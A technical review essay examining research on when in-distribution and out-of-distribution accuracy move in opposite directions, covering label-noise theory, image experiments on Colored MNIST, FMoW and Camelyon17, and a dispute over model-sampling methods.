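The proof bounds the score after the shift, w·x + Σ wᵢδᵢ. The first term, w·x, is at most C. The second has a mean of at most −γ Σ |wᵢ|, which is at most −τγm because each of the m weights is at least τ in size. The mean score is therefore at most C − τγm, which is zero or less under the margin condition. The score can stay positive only if Σ wᵢδᵢ exceeds its mean by at least τγm − C.

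Such a deviation is improbable because it is a sum of m independent terms. The variance of the sum is at most mσ²M², and the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for sums of this kind, puts the probability of so large a deviation at no more than

exp( −(τγm − C)² / (2mσ²M²) ).

The exponent is −Γ, rearranged. The derivation in the June 2024 preprint drops a factor in an intermediate line, but the result is correct. It holds because, as in the two invented classifiers, the harmful mean grows with m while the random part grows only with √m.

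### The bound in numbers

Suppose that all nuisance weights are between τ = 0.1 and M = 0.2 in size, that γ = 0.25 and σ² = 0.001 as in the simulation, and that the largest positive score is C = 1. With 100 nuisance features, τγm is 2.5, which is above 1, so the margin condition holds. Then

Γ = 100 × (0.025 − 0.01)² / (2 × 0.001 × 0.04) ≈ 281,

and the probability that a positive example keeps its positive score is at most e⁻²⁸¹, or practically zero. With 20 nuisance features, τγm is 0.5. The margin condition fails, and the theorem gives no bound at all.

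| Nuisance features used | τγm | Γ | Probability of losing a positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | – | no bound |
| 41 | 1.025 | 0.19 | at least 17% |
| 42 | 1.05 | 0.74 | at least 52% |
| 45 | 1.125 | 4.3 | at least 98.7% |
| 50 | 1.25 | 15.6 | above 99.9999% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 281 | practically 100% |

The bound rises from no guarantee to near certainty between 40 and 45 features. The rise is so sharp because the simulated shift has very small variance. With 100 features, the shift lowers the score by at least 2.5, while its random part has a standard deviation of at most 0.063, so the outcome hardly depends on chance.

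The classifier can still fail when the theorem gives no bound. With 20 features, the shift lowers the score by between 0.5 and 1, so examples with smaller positive scores are likely to cross the decision boundary. The theorem covers only shifts large enough to flip even the most confident positive example.

Multiplying all the weights by ten changes nothing, because τ, M and C grow together and Γ stays the same. So more training data would make OOD accuracy fall only if it increased the total nuisance weight faster than it increased the margins, since a larger weight on feature 1 protects the examples that feature 1 classifies correctly.

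If the shift in this example had random signs, γ would typically have a magnitude of about 0.025 and be negative half the time. Even a positive γ of that size would make τγm 0.25 with 100 features, so the margin condition would fail. The theorem therefore depends as heavily on an opposing shift as the simulation does.

The theorem shows that a classifier with certain weights fails under certain shifts. It doesn't involve the training procedure, label noise or ID accuracy, and it doesn't by itself establish a negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy across classifiers. That also requires showing that classifiers with higher ID accuracy tend to have such weights. Corollary 2 and Proposition 3 are meant to supply the missing parts.

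### Corollary 2: from one example to a population

Real classifiers make some very confident predictions. Margins in the simulation reached about 16, far too large for the theorem's margin condition. Corollary 2 relaxes this condition by counting only examples with a margin of at most τγm/2. For each of the two classes, it takes the share of all examples that the classifier puts in that class with such a margin, and ρ is the larger share. The probability that the shift changes a prediction is then at least ρ times a factor that is close to 1 when Γ is large. With the numbers above and 100 nuisance features, nearly every example classified as positive with a score below 1.25 would be reclassified as negative.

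In the simulation, Sanyal and colleagues found that the actual OOD error was very close to the share of positive examples whose margin was below τγm. They treat τγm here as roughly equal to γ Σ |wᵢ|, the average amount by which the shift lowers the score. Because the simulated shift hardly varies around its mean, a positive example is misclassified after the shift almost exactly when its original score is below that amount, so the agreement confirms the arithmetic of the shift more than it tests the theory.

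Corollary 2 also covers a mixed shift, which sometimes lowers scores and sometimes raises them, but the preprint's proof for this case has a mistake. It treats a positive example as able to change sides when the shift raises its score, although a higher score only makes the prediction more secure. If nearly all examples had small positive scores and the shift went each way half the time, the formula would put the share of changed predictions near 100%, when the true share would be about half. The formula is right when both predicted classes have equal shares of examples whose predictions the shift could change, but Sanyal and colleagues present it as an extension to imbalanced classes. The mistake doesn't affect the simulation, where the shift only lowers scores.

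A changed prediction is not necessarily an error either, because the change corrects any example the classifier had wrong. The corollary therefore implies only that OOD error is at least the share of changed predictions minus the ID error. Suppose a classifier has 65% ID accuracy and predicts each class half the time. If all its positive predictions become negative, 50% of its predictions change, and the guaranteed OOD error is only 50 − 35 = 15%. In the balanced simulation, the actual OOD error would be 50%.

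The most consequential problem is that 1 − ρ is not an upper bound on ID error in general, although Sanyal and colleagues state that it is. ρ depends only on the classifier's scores, not on the true labels. If a classifier has 10% ID error and ρ = 0.5, swapping the true label of every example raises the ID error to 90% but leaves 1 − ρ at 0.5. If the bound held, a larger ρ would mean a worse guarantee on OOD data and a better one on ID data, so accuracy-on-the-wrong-line would follow from a single quantity. Without the bound, the corollary does not connect high ID accuracy with low OOD accuracy.

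### Proposition 3: from label noise to nuisance weights

The remaining step is to show that training on wrong labels produces the required weights. Proposition 3 addresses this in a simplified regression problem. The correct label of each example is the value of feature 1, and noise reverses the label's sign in some examples. The classifier is the minimum-norm interpolator, meaning that its weights have the smallest sum of squares among all weights that reproduce every training label exactly. Roughly, the proposition is that if reproducing the noise pattern from the nuisance features alone requires large weights, then the interpolator's largest nuisance weight is also large.

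Even if this is true, it doesn't establish the condition in Theorem 1, because the theorem's τ is a lower bound on the smallest nuisance weight in use, while the proposition concerns the largest. A minimum-norm interpolator normally gives some weight to every nuisance feature, and many of these weights are tiny, so its τ could be close to zero even when its largest weight is considerable.

The preprint's proof is also faulty. One step bounds the sum of the squares of n standard normal values by 2 log(n/β₁), where β₁ is a small probability of failure. The sum is nearly always close to n. For 300 examples it is about 300, give or take 25, whereas the bound with β₁ = 0.01 is 20.6. The error comes from a lemma that treats a limit on each squared value as a limit on their sum. Replacing the logarithm with n leaves a useful result only when the nuisance features greatly outnumber the training examples,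 which they didn't in the simulation. Sanyal and colleagues published the paper at the AISTATS conference in 2025, and it would be worth checking the proof in that version before relying on the proposition.

A simpler argument recovers part of the intuition. Suppose that all the features in the regression problem have variance 1, that feature 1 has mean zero and that 20% of the labels have the wrong sign. The best multiple of feature 1 then leaves about 64% of the variation in the labels unexplained, and an interpolator has to produce all of that from nuisance features. With n examples and k nuisance features, this requires nuisance weights of total length (the square root of their summed squares) at least about

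0.8√n / (√n + √k).

For 299 nuisance features, the minimum is about 0.29 with 100 examples and 0.38 with 250. Without label noise it is zero, because feature 1 reproduces every label by itself. Wrong labels therefore force an interpolating linear model to put weight on nuisance features, and the minimum grows with the amount of data. The argument does not bound the smallest weight or determine how many features share the total, so it doesn't establish the conditions of Theorem 1 either.

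The theorem proves a lower bound on OOD error for classifiers with many nuisance weights of similar size, under a shift that opposes those weights. The evidence that noisy labels and larger training sets produce such classifiers, and raise their ID accuracy in the process, comes from one simulated problem with a few hundred examples.

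## Colored MNIST and satellite images with wrong training labels

Sanyal and colleagues also ran two experiments with neural networks and images. Whereas each classifier in the linear simulation faced its own shift, all the models in each image experiment faced the same OOD test set. The shift in this test set weakened the link between the label and a spurious feature that the models were all likely to use: colour in one dataset and geographical region in the other.

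### Coloured digits at four noise rates

MNIST is a set of small images of handwritten digits. Sanyal and colleagues turned it into a two-class problem by labelling each image by whether its digit was below 5, and then flipped some labels at random. They also coloured the digits so colour partly predicted the label. In the resulting dataset, Colored MNIST, the digit's shape is the signal feature and its colour is the spurious one.

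The networks had three layers, with widths from 16 to 2,048 units. Each trained for 1,000 steps, with the aim of interpolating the training data. The OOD test used correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label.

Sanyal and colleagues repeated this at four rates of label noise. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy at the two lower rates, but lower OOD accuracy at the two higher rates. The results are four scatter plots with no correlation coefficients, so they show the direction of each trend better than its strength.

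Some of the networks may not have interpolated. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), similar networks trained with the same optimiser memorised 96% to 98% of the corrupted labels in 200 passes through the data, but none reached 99.9% training accuracy. A network of width 16 can memorise far less than one of width 2,048. The networks on each plot may therefore differ in how many wrong labels they memorised, as well as in how well they learned the shapes.

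### How well colour predicted the label

Sanyal and colleagues took the training images from two domains, in which they set the link between colour and label to 0.35 and 0.7. They set it to 0.1 for the OOD test. The preprint does not make clear whether these numbers are correlations or the shares of images whose colour matches the label. With two equally common classes, a correlation of r means that colour matches the label in a share (1 + r)/2 of images.

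| Meaning of the numbers | Colour matches label in training (average) | Colour matches label in the OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Match rates | 52.5% | 10% |
| Correlations | 76% | 55% |

If they are match rates, colour is almost useless in training, and a network gains little by relying on it. Sanyal and colleagues call the link in the test set "smaller", which fits correlations better, because a match rate of 10% is a strong link in the opposite direction. But other work on Colored MNIST uses match rates. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) trains on domains with match rates of 90% and 80% and tests at 10%.

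If the numbers are correlations, the falling trend might be unrelated to memorisation. The order of the description suggests that Sanyal and colleagues coloured the digits after corrupting the labels, so colour would follow the wrong labels as well as the right ones. At 25% label noise, shape would predict 75% of the training labels and colour 76%. If the ID test also used noisy labels, which the description doesn't rule out, a network that switched from shape to colour would gain about one point of ID accuracy, while its OOD accuracy would fall from nearly 100% to 55%.

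Sanyal and colleagues say their training method, which minimises the average loss over the two domains, is meant to be robust to distribution shift. With domains of equal size, it is the same as ordinary training on the pooled images, so the experiment is not evidence that robust training methods fail under label noise.

### Satellite images with a planted link between region and label

The satellite experiment has no such problem with the order of steps, because the region is a fact about each photograph. The images come from Functional Map of the World (FMoW), the satellite collection that gave Miller and colleagues a nearly straight rising line, and the task is to identify the kind of building or land use. Sanyal and colleagues used a variant, FMoW-CS, that ties labels to regions, and kept one label for each of five regions:

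| Region | Label |
|---|---|
| Asia | Military facility |
| Europe | Smokestack |
| Africa | Place of worship |
| Americas | Recreational facility |
| Oceania | Single-unit housing |

In training, 90% of the images follow this pairing. The OOD test uses later images from the original benchmark, which does not have the planted pairing, so both the date of the images and the link between region and label differ from training.

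Sanyal and colleagues corrupted the training labels with a probability of 0.5, but fewer than half may have been wrong. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a label drawn at random from all K classes is sometimes the original one, so corruption at rate p changes only p − p/K of the labels. With five classes and a rate of 0.5, that is 40%. If the replacement always differed from the original, 50% were wrong. In both cases the correct label is still far more common than any single wrong one, so the images contain enough information to learn the task.

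They then fine-tuned about 400 networks pretrained on ImageNet, using four sizes of ResNet and one DenseNet. They varied the learning rate, the width and the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

| Training labels | Region tied to label | Networks interpolate | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Yes | Yes | Negative |
| Correct | Yes | Yes | Positive |
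| Noisy | Yes | No | Positive, but weaker than with correct labels |
| Noisy | No | Not stated | Almost none |

The trend reversed only when noisy labels, a spurious region link and interpolation were all present. With the region link but correct labels, networks that interpolated still showed a rising trend. Label noise alone almost entirely removed the correlation, so ID accuracy could no longer help a developer choose a model for later images.

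The evidence on interpolation is weaker than the evidence on noise. The networks that did not interpolate were stopped early, regularised more strongly or narrower, so they differed from the others in several ways. Some may have learned too little to do well on either test, and a mixture of poor and good networks tends to produce a rising trend by itself. A better comparison would use networks with the same range of ID accuracies and vary only how many wrong labels they had memorised. Sanyal and colleagues suspect that fitting noisy labels weakens the trend gradually, even before the fit is exact.

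### How a spurious feature enlarges the nuisance space

Unlike the simulated data, the satellite images have no fixed list of nuisance features, and much of their detail helps predict the label. Sanyal and colleagues argue that a spurious feature can make this detail act as nuisance features for the model. Spurious features are often simpler than signal features, so a model learns them first. Once it has a simple rule that fits most of the training data, learning the harder features improves the fit less.

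For example, a network that has learned to label African images "place of worship" is right for about 90% of them before label noise is added. It can fit those images without using the shape of a dome or a courtyard. It still has to fit the exceptions, such as an African smokestack or an image with a wrong label, and it can do so by memorising details peculiar to each one. Those details can include domes and courtyards, as well as shadows and parked cars.

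In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) built a small model of this process. All the labels are correct, and each example has a signal feature, a spurious feature that matches the label in 90% of training examples and 50% of test examples, and random features that differ between examples. The spurious feature has a larger scale, so a classifier learns it first.

When Bayat and colleagues made the random features negligible, the classifier first learned the spurious feature and misclassified the exceptions, then learned the signal feature and classified new examples correctly. With the random features present, it memorised the exceptions instead. This brought its training loss to zero, leaving no error that learning the signal feature could reduce. They proved that in the limit of a large training set, with enough random features and a strong enough spurious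 one, the classifier fits every training example but follows the spurious feature on every new one. Its accuracy would then be 90% on new data like the training data and 50% on the test data.

Bayat and colleagues use this model, which has no label noise, to explain why OOD accuracy can be low. They do not examine how OOD accuracy varies with ID accuracy across models, so their result is consistent with the rising trend among satellite networks that interpolated correct labels. A whole family of networks can do badly on images that break the region pattern, while the better networks in the family still do better on both tests.

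Memorisation is also not always harmful. In a second experiment, Bayat and colleagues added noise to the targets of a regression and varied the scale of the random features. With small random features, the model learned the true function and memorised the noise in narrow spikes around the training points, so it still predicted well elsewhere. When the random features were ten times as large, it only partly learned the function. The damage from a given amount of label noise therefore depends on how much the inputs help the model memorise it.

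### Why label noise favours the spurious feature

Qiao and Low analysed label noise and spurious features together in a linear classifier with more features than training examples. They compared two classifiers that fit every training label. One uses the signal features and memorises the examples they misclassify, and the other does the same with the spurious features. Gradient descent tends towards the classifier with the smaller sum of squared weights, and each memorised example adds to that sum.

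Suppose the spurious feature matches the correct label in 900 of 1,000 examples. Without label noise, a classifier that uses the signal has nothing to memorise, while one that uses the spurious feature has to memorise the 100 exceptions. With 25% noise, the signal classifier has to memorise the 250 wrong labels. The spurious classifier has to memorise 300 examples, made up of 75 exceptions with correct labels and 225 other examples with wrong labels.

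| Wrong labels | Signal classifier memorises | Spurious classifier memorises | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 180 | 80 |
| 25% | 250 | 300 | 50 |
| 40% | 400 | 420 | 20 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 0 |

The advantage of the signal classifier shrinks as the noise increases. Against this advantage stands the size of the weights on the features themselves, which Qiao and Low assume to be larger for signal features because these are harder to learn. Their theorem gives the point at which the spurious classifier becomes the smaller one. With high probability, this happens if

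S − P ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C

where S and P are the sums of squared weights on the signal and spurious features, n is the number of examples, γ is the share of correct labels that the spurious feature matches, η is the noise rate and C is the average cost of memorising one example. The product n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) is the last column of the table.

By the same count, when 40% of the satellite image labels are wrong, a rule based on the object has 400 exceptions per 1,000 images and a rule based on the region has 450. Without noise, the numbers are 0 and 100. The noise therefore halves the advantage of learning to recognise the object, and leaves many exceptions to memorise under either rule.

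Qiao and Low's simulation supported the theorem. They used 1,000 examples, 3,000 nuisance features and a spurious feature that matched the correct label 99% of the time. Without noise, ordinary training classified even the exceptions almost perfectly. As they added noise, errors on the exceptions rose much faster than errors on the rest, and the decision boundary tilted towards the spurious feature.

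Qiao and Low reach the opposite conclusion from Sanyal and colleagues about the value of more data. The right side of the inequality grows with n, which favours the signal classifier, and in Qiao and Low's simulation more data reduced errors in every group despite the noise. The conclusions differ because Qiao and Low's test data change how often the spurious feature matches the label and leave the nuisance features unchanged, while the shift in Sanyal and colleagues' simulation moves every nuisance feature against the classifier. Sanyal and colleagues' claim that more data may make things worse rests on the linear simulation, since neither of their image experiments varied the size of the training set.

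### Planted noise and measured error rates

In the abstract of the published paper, Sanyal and colleagues describe this evidence as coming from "real datasets", but they added both the spurious links and the label noise to the real images. The experiments show that the reversal can happen in neural networks. How often it happens in practice depends partly on how much less label noise ordinary datasets have than the experiments did.

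*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated label error rates in ten standard datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five people then checked each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 0.54% |
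| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | Web photographs | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |

The average over the ten datasets was at least 3.3%. These figures are lower bounds because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) used trained annotators to review the whole ImageNet validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, twice the earlier estimate. The rate in the satellite experiment was still three to four times as high. The experiment included no rate between zero and 0.5, so it can't show how much noise the reversal requires.

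Both studies measured errors in test or validation data, and training sets may have more. Northcutt and colleagues found more errors in datasets that were collected more automatically, which suggests that error rates in large web datasets could exceed those in the table.

Unlike random flips, the real errors that Northcutt and colleagues confirmed were also mainly systematic. For example, a tiger is more likely to be labelled "cheetah" than "CD player". A model can learn a consistent confusion as a general rule, but it can match a random flip only by memorising the example. A dataset with 10% systematic errors may therefore cause less memorisation than one with 10% random flips.

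Systematic errors can mislead model selection in another way, because the held-out labels contain them too. On the mislabelled ImageNet images, larger networks matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the prevalence of mislabelled images rose by 6%, but a developer with only the original labels would not see this change in ranking.

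There is some evidence that label noise does harm at rates close to the measured ones. Qiao and Low fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on two photographic datasets with spurious features. In Waterbirds, the background correlates with the kind of bird, and in CelebA, gender correlates with hair colour. They scored each model on its worst group, the combination of label and spurious feature on which it was least accurate. Random noise in 10% of the training labels lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 88.1% to 63.1% on CelebA. However, Qiao and Low did not plot ID against OOD accuracy across models, so their results do not show a reversed line.

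In *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, Lu and Wang (2025) flipped 25% of the training labels in PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. As training continued, the network fitted more of the wrong labels and its accuracy on an unseen style fell, while ID accuracy stayed level. The usual relation between ID and OOD accuracy broke down here at a lower noise rate and without a planted spurious feature, but it did not reverse, because ID accuracy did not rise.

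### Early stopping and regularisation

Among the satellite networks that did not interpolate, OOD accuracy still rose with ID accuracy. This gives developers with noisy labels a reason to prevent an exact fit to the training data, either by stopping training earlier or by regularising strongly. ID accuracy would then be somewhat useful again for comparing models. However, a rising trend does not mean that OOD accuracy is high, and Sanyal and colleagues do not report how these networks compared with the others on the OOD test.

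Developers can use training accuracy to detect memorised label errors. If a developer estimates that 10% of the training labels are wrong at random, a model that matches 99% of the labels has memorised most of the errors. Weight decay alone is no protection, since the Colored MNIST networks were trained with a similar penalty and still showed a falling trend at high noise. Qiao and Low also found signs that this kind of penalty may not help, because the spurious classifier often has the smaller weights.

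Early stopping works when a network learns the general pattern before it memorises the wrong labels. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization*, for example, networks trained for five passes through data with 40% of the labels corrupted had memorised at most 3% of the corrupted labels and still predicted the correct label for 95.7% of those examples. Accuracy on correctly labelled test data peaked between the third and sixth pass, then declined. In *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 also eventually fitted nearly all the corrupted labels and lost test accuracy.

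In both cases ID accuracy falls as memorisation sets in, so a developer with correctly labelled ID test data can see when to stop training. In Lu and Wang's experiment on PACS, OOD accuracy fell while ID accuracy stayed level, so ID accuracy could not have shown when to stop. On arithmetic tasks where each training step used the whole dataset, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones, so stopping early would not have prevented them from fitting the wrong labels.

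Pretraining may limit memorisation by shortening the training that follows. Qiao and Low observed little memorisation on Waterbirds even with a strong spurious feature, and suggest that a pretrained network trains for too few steps to memorise much. The satellite networks were pretrained too, but Sanyal and colleagues trained some of them until they matched every label. Few developers would do that deliberately with so many labels wrong, so the reversed trend may result from a training practice they can avoid.

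### Tests of other remedies

Several training methods aim to make models rely on features that work across domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), for example, penalises a model if rescaling its outputs would improve its predictions in any one training domain. Qiao and Low showed that a strong IRM penalty also limits memorisation, because it lowers the model's confidence in a training example when that confidence gets too high.

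On Colored MNIST with noisy labels, IRM clearly beat ordinary training. After 20,000 steps with 25% noise, it had memorised few of the wrong labels, while ordinary training had memorised many. IRM lost this advantage on photographs. On Waterbirds with 10% noise, its worst-group accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 61.4% for ordinary training. Across four benchmarks with shifts between domains, Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, performed best, and ordinary training did nearly as well.

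Lu and Wang's remedy is to attach extra classifiers to the intermediate layers of a trained network, ignore the labels of examples on which these classifiers are uncertain, and combine their predictions. On PACS with 25% noise, average OOD accuracy was 76.7% with ordinary training and 83.7% with their method. Most of the gain came from an improved training recipe they built on, which reached 82.4% without the extra classifiers. They found that the noise did little harm on VLCS, a benchmark made from four collections of photographs, although Qiao and Low had measured losses there. *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025), which proposes another remedy, calls the combination of label noise and domain shift an open problem.

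Remedies for spurious features and remedies for label noise can also work against each other. Bayat and colleagues propose a method that gives more weight to examples that a model gets wrong when they are held out of its training, since these are often exceptions to a spurious pattern. On CelebA with its original labels, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 92.4%. But a model also gets held-out mislabelled examples wrong, so the method would probably give them more weight too. Lu and Wang's method could instead ignore useful exceptions. A network may fail to distinguish a correctly labelled African smokestack from a mislabelled place of worship, and ignoring both labels would remove some of the evidence that region is a poor guide to the label.

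## Tumour slides, waterbirds and arXiv papers: inverse correlations without added noise

ID and OOD accuracy can also move in opposite directions without added label noise. The most closely studied case is Camelyon17-WILDS, a set of microscope images of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals. A model decides whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. The OOD images come from a hospital that contributed no training images, and hospitals differ in how they stain and scan their slides.

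Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy on this dataset. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. The variation persisted when they averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation, and strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced the variation without eliminating it.

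They suspected that part of the cause was that patches from the same slide or hospital are similar, so a test set has fewer independent examples than patches. When they imitated this on CIFAR-10 with altered copies of a few images, repetition in the test set increased the OOD variation far more than repetition in the training set did. This could explain why the results scatter widely, but not why OOD accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises.

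### Retraining the last layer

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (NeurIPS 2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues found a falling trend within the Camelyon17 scatter. They started with ten DenseNet-121 image networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random seeds. In each network, they froze every layer except the last, a linear classifier, and retrained it from ten new random seeds for 1 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data). This gave 1,000 models, which they plotted separately for each of the ten original networks.

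In nearly all the plots, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. The trend came from the number of epochs, since the retraining seed made little difference. It was also small, with each accuracy varying by only about two points in enlarged plots for a second OOD test set.

To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained 24 copies of the last layer at a time and penalised similarity between them. The penalty was larger when a small change in each feature would affect two copies' highest class scores in similar ways. This pushed the copies to rely on different features. Some had lower ID accuracy and higher OOD accuracy than any normally trained model. In the clearest plots, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy, reached a peak and then fell.

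Teney and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty to get a wide range of ID accuracies, and few developers would train a classifier this way. The experiment therefore shows that the frozen features allow classifiers with better OOD accuracy than normal training produces, but it doesn't show how often a developer would face the trade-off. Methods that use extra knowledge about the images have exceeded both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in these plots, so the trade-off is not a limit on the task.

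### An example with two cues

A model can gain ID accuracy and lose OOD accuracy by switching from a stable cue to an unstable one. Suppose a stable cue, such as the shape of the cells, indicates the right label 75% of the time in every hospital. A background cue, such as the tint of the stain, is right for 90% of ID images but only 10% of OOD images. If a model follows the background cue on a random share p of the images and the stable cue on the rest, then

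ID accuracy = 0.75 + 0.15p

OOD accuracy = 0.75 − 0.65p

| Share of images on which the model follows the background | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 25% | 78.8% | 58.8% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 42.5% |
| 75% | 86.3% | 26.3% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 10.0% |

For each point of ID accuracy gained, OOD accuracy falls by 4.3 points. A developer who selects models by ID accuracy will choose the one that classifies 10% of OOD images correctly. All the labels are correct, and no model has memorised anything.

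The line slopes downward only because the background cue is less accurate than the stable cue on OOD images. If the background cue were right for 80% of OOD images, it would still be less accurate than on ID images, but OOD accuracy would be 0.75 + 0.05p and would rise with ID accuracy.

Models also differ in how accurately they use the stable cue. Suppose two models each rely on the background for half the images and on the stable cue for the rest. If one is right 65% of the time when it uses the stable cue and the other 75%, the second is five points more accurate overall, both in distribution and OOD. The direction of the line depends on whether models differ mainly in how accurately they use the stable cue or mainly in which cue they use. This could explain why OOD accuracy on Camelyon17 first rose and then fell, although Teney and colleagues did not examine which features their classifiers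 used.

### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on five other datasets, this time without the similarity penalty. They trained each model with ten random seeds and recorded its ID and OOD accuracy after every epoch. They stated in the preprint that they had chosen the datasets without knowing how the two accuracies were related on them, which makes it less likely that they picked favourable cases. They reported inverse patterns on four of the five datasets, but only two were clear throughout.

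| Dataset | Task | OOD measure | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Assign a paper's abstract to one of 172 categories | Accuracy in a different period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Accuracy on the worst group | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Accuracy on the worst group | Trade-off when training the whole model, minimal when training only the last layer |
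| WildTime-Yearbook | Classify portraits as male or female | Accuracy in a different period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | Predict a patient's return to hospital | A ranking score in a different period | Mostly rising |

For the arXiv abstracts, they fine-tuned BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and compared ordinary training with methods that balance the classes, blend training examples or adjust predictions for changed class frequencies. The trade-off appeared both between methods and within single training runs, where the epoch with the best ID accuracy did not have the best OOD accuracy.

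Changing class frequencies may be part of the reason. If a field grows quickly, a model that has learned each category's old share of papers will do well on old abstracts but predict the growing category too rarely on new ones. The unstable cue would then be how common each category is, rather than anything in the text of the abstracts.

In Waterbirds, most training images show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land, but the test set has no such link. OOD accuracy here is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. Teney and colleagues found that ID accuracy and worst-group accuracy moved in opposite directions, whether they fine-tuned a whole ResNet-50 or trained only a linear classifier on its frozen features. In one of the two plots, ID accuracy ranges from 87% to 97% and worst-group accuracy from 52% to 88%, so a small gain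 in ID accuracy could come with a large loss in worst-group accuracy.

Waterbirds is weaker evidence about natural data because its creators deliberately linked bird and background. Some methods also give equal weight to all four groups in training, which is meant to raise worst-group accuracy even if average accuracy falls. The trade-off between methods is therefore partly intentional, but this doesn't explain the trade-off between epochs of the same run.

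### The dispute over how to sample models

A much larger study found no inverse correlations. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks of nine architectures and evaluated them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. On some pairs, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy. On others, models with nearly equal ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracies, every model failed on the OOD data, or there was no clear trend. The researchers acknowledged that trade-offs might exist but expected them to be uncommon unless someone had chosen the test set adversarially. They advised developers who want better OOD accuracy to concentrate on ID accuracy.

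Teney and colleagues replied that such studies had missed inverse correlations because of how they sampled models. Wenzel and colleagues used two learning rates and trained for either 10 or 100 epochs. These were the best-performing settings from a larger search, and none was repeated with different seeds. Selecting models this way can leave out those with somewhat lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy.

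To demonstrate the problem, Teney and colleagues took their own normally trained Camelyon17 models, kept only those retrained for 10 epochs, and put all ten original networks on one plot. The falling trends disappeared, and the points formed a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had found on this dataset. Three networks with invented accuracies show how this happens:

| Original network | ID and OOD accuracy after 1 epoch | ID and OOD accuracy after 10 epochs |
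|---|---|---|
| A | 96.5%, 62% | 97.5%, 60% |
| B | 96.6%, 72% | 97.4%, 70% |
| C | 96.4%, 82% | 97.6%, 80% |

With further training, each network gains about one point of ID accuracy and loses two points of OOD accuracy. After 10 epochs, all three have almost the same ID accuracy, but their OOD accuracies differ by up to 20 points. A plot of the last column alone is a vertical line and doesn't show how accuracy changed during training.

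The demonstration shows that a plot like Wenzel and colleagues' can hide a falling trend, but not that most of their plots do. On two of their ten tasks, OfficeHome and DomainNet, nearly every pair of datasets showed a clear rising trend. Across all tasks, the average rank correlation between ID and OOD error was about 0.49, much weaker than the near-perfect linear relationship on CIFAR-10.

Even on Camelyon17, ID accuracy was useful for choosing an architecture. Wenzel and colleagues report the average errors of nine architectures after tuning on ID data. ID error ranges from 2.2% to 4.1% and OOD error from 13.7% to 21.4%, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 between them. The OOD figures have standard errors of 1.5 to 4.5 points, so the exact order is uncertain. These results are compatible with Teney and colleagues', because ID accuracy can be a good guide to which architecture to use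 even if it is a bad guide to when to stop training.

Teney and colleagues also suggested that the pattern depends on the size of the shift, with rising lines for mild shifts and falling lines for larger ones. They called this ordering informal, and Wenzel and colleagues' data give it little support, because the correlation between ID and OOD error seemed not to depend on how much accuracy models lost on the OOD data. In the two-cue example, too, the line's direction depends on whether the background cue becomes a worse predictor than the stable one, and a measure of the overall shift would not show this.

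The two groups largely agree on a remedy. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on other OOD datasets for the same task predicted OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy did, and Teney and colleagues recommend tracking performance on several distributions.

### A theorem about adding a spurious feature

Teney and colleagues also give a theorem for linear regression where some features have the same relation to the target in both distributions. Each spurious feature equals the target plus random noise, whose size differs between the distributions. Under these assumptions, adding a spurious feature to the model lowers its ID loss and, if the noise changes enough, raises its OOD loss.

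This is true only if the coefficients are fitted on ID data. The proof does this and applies the same coefficients to both distributions, as a developer without OOD labels would have to do. The formula in the theorem's statement instead calculates the OOD loss with coefficients fitted on OOD data. An extra feature could then never raise that loss, because the fit could give it a weight of zero. The formula also subtracts the losses in the wrong order.

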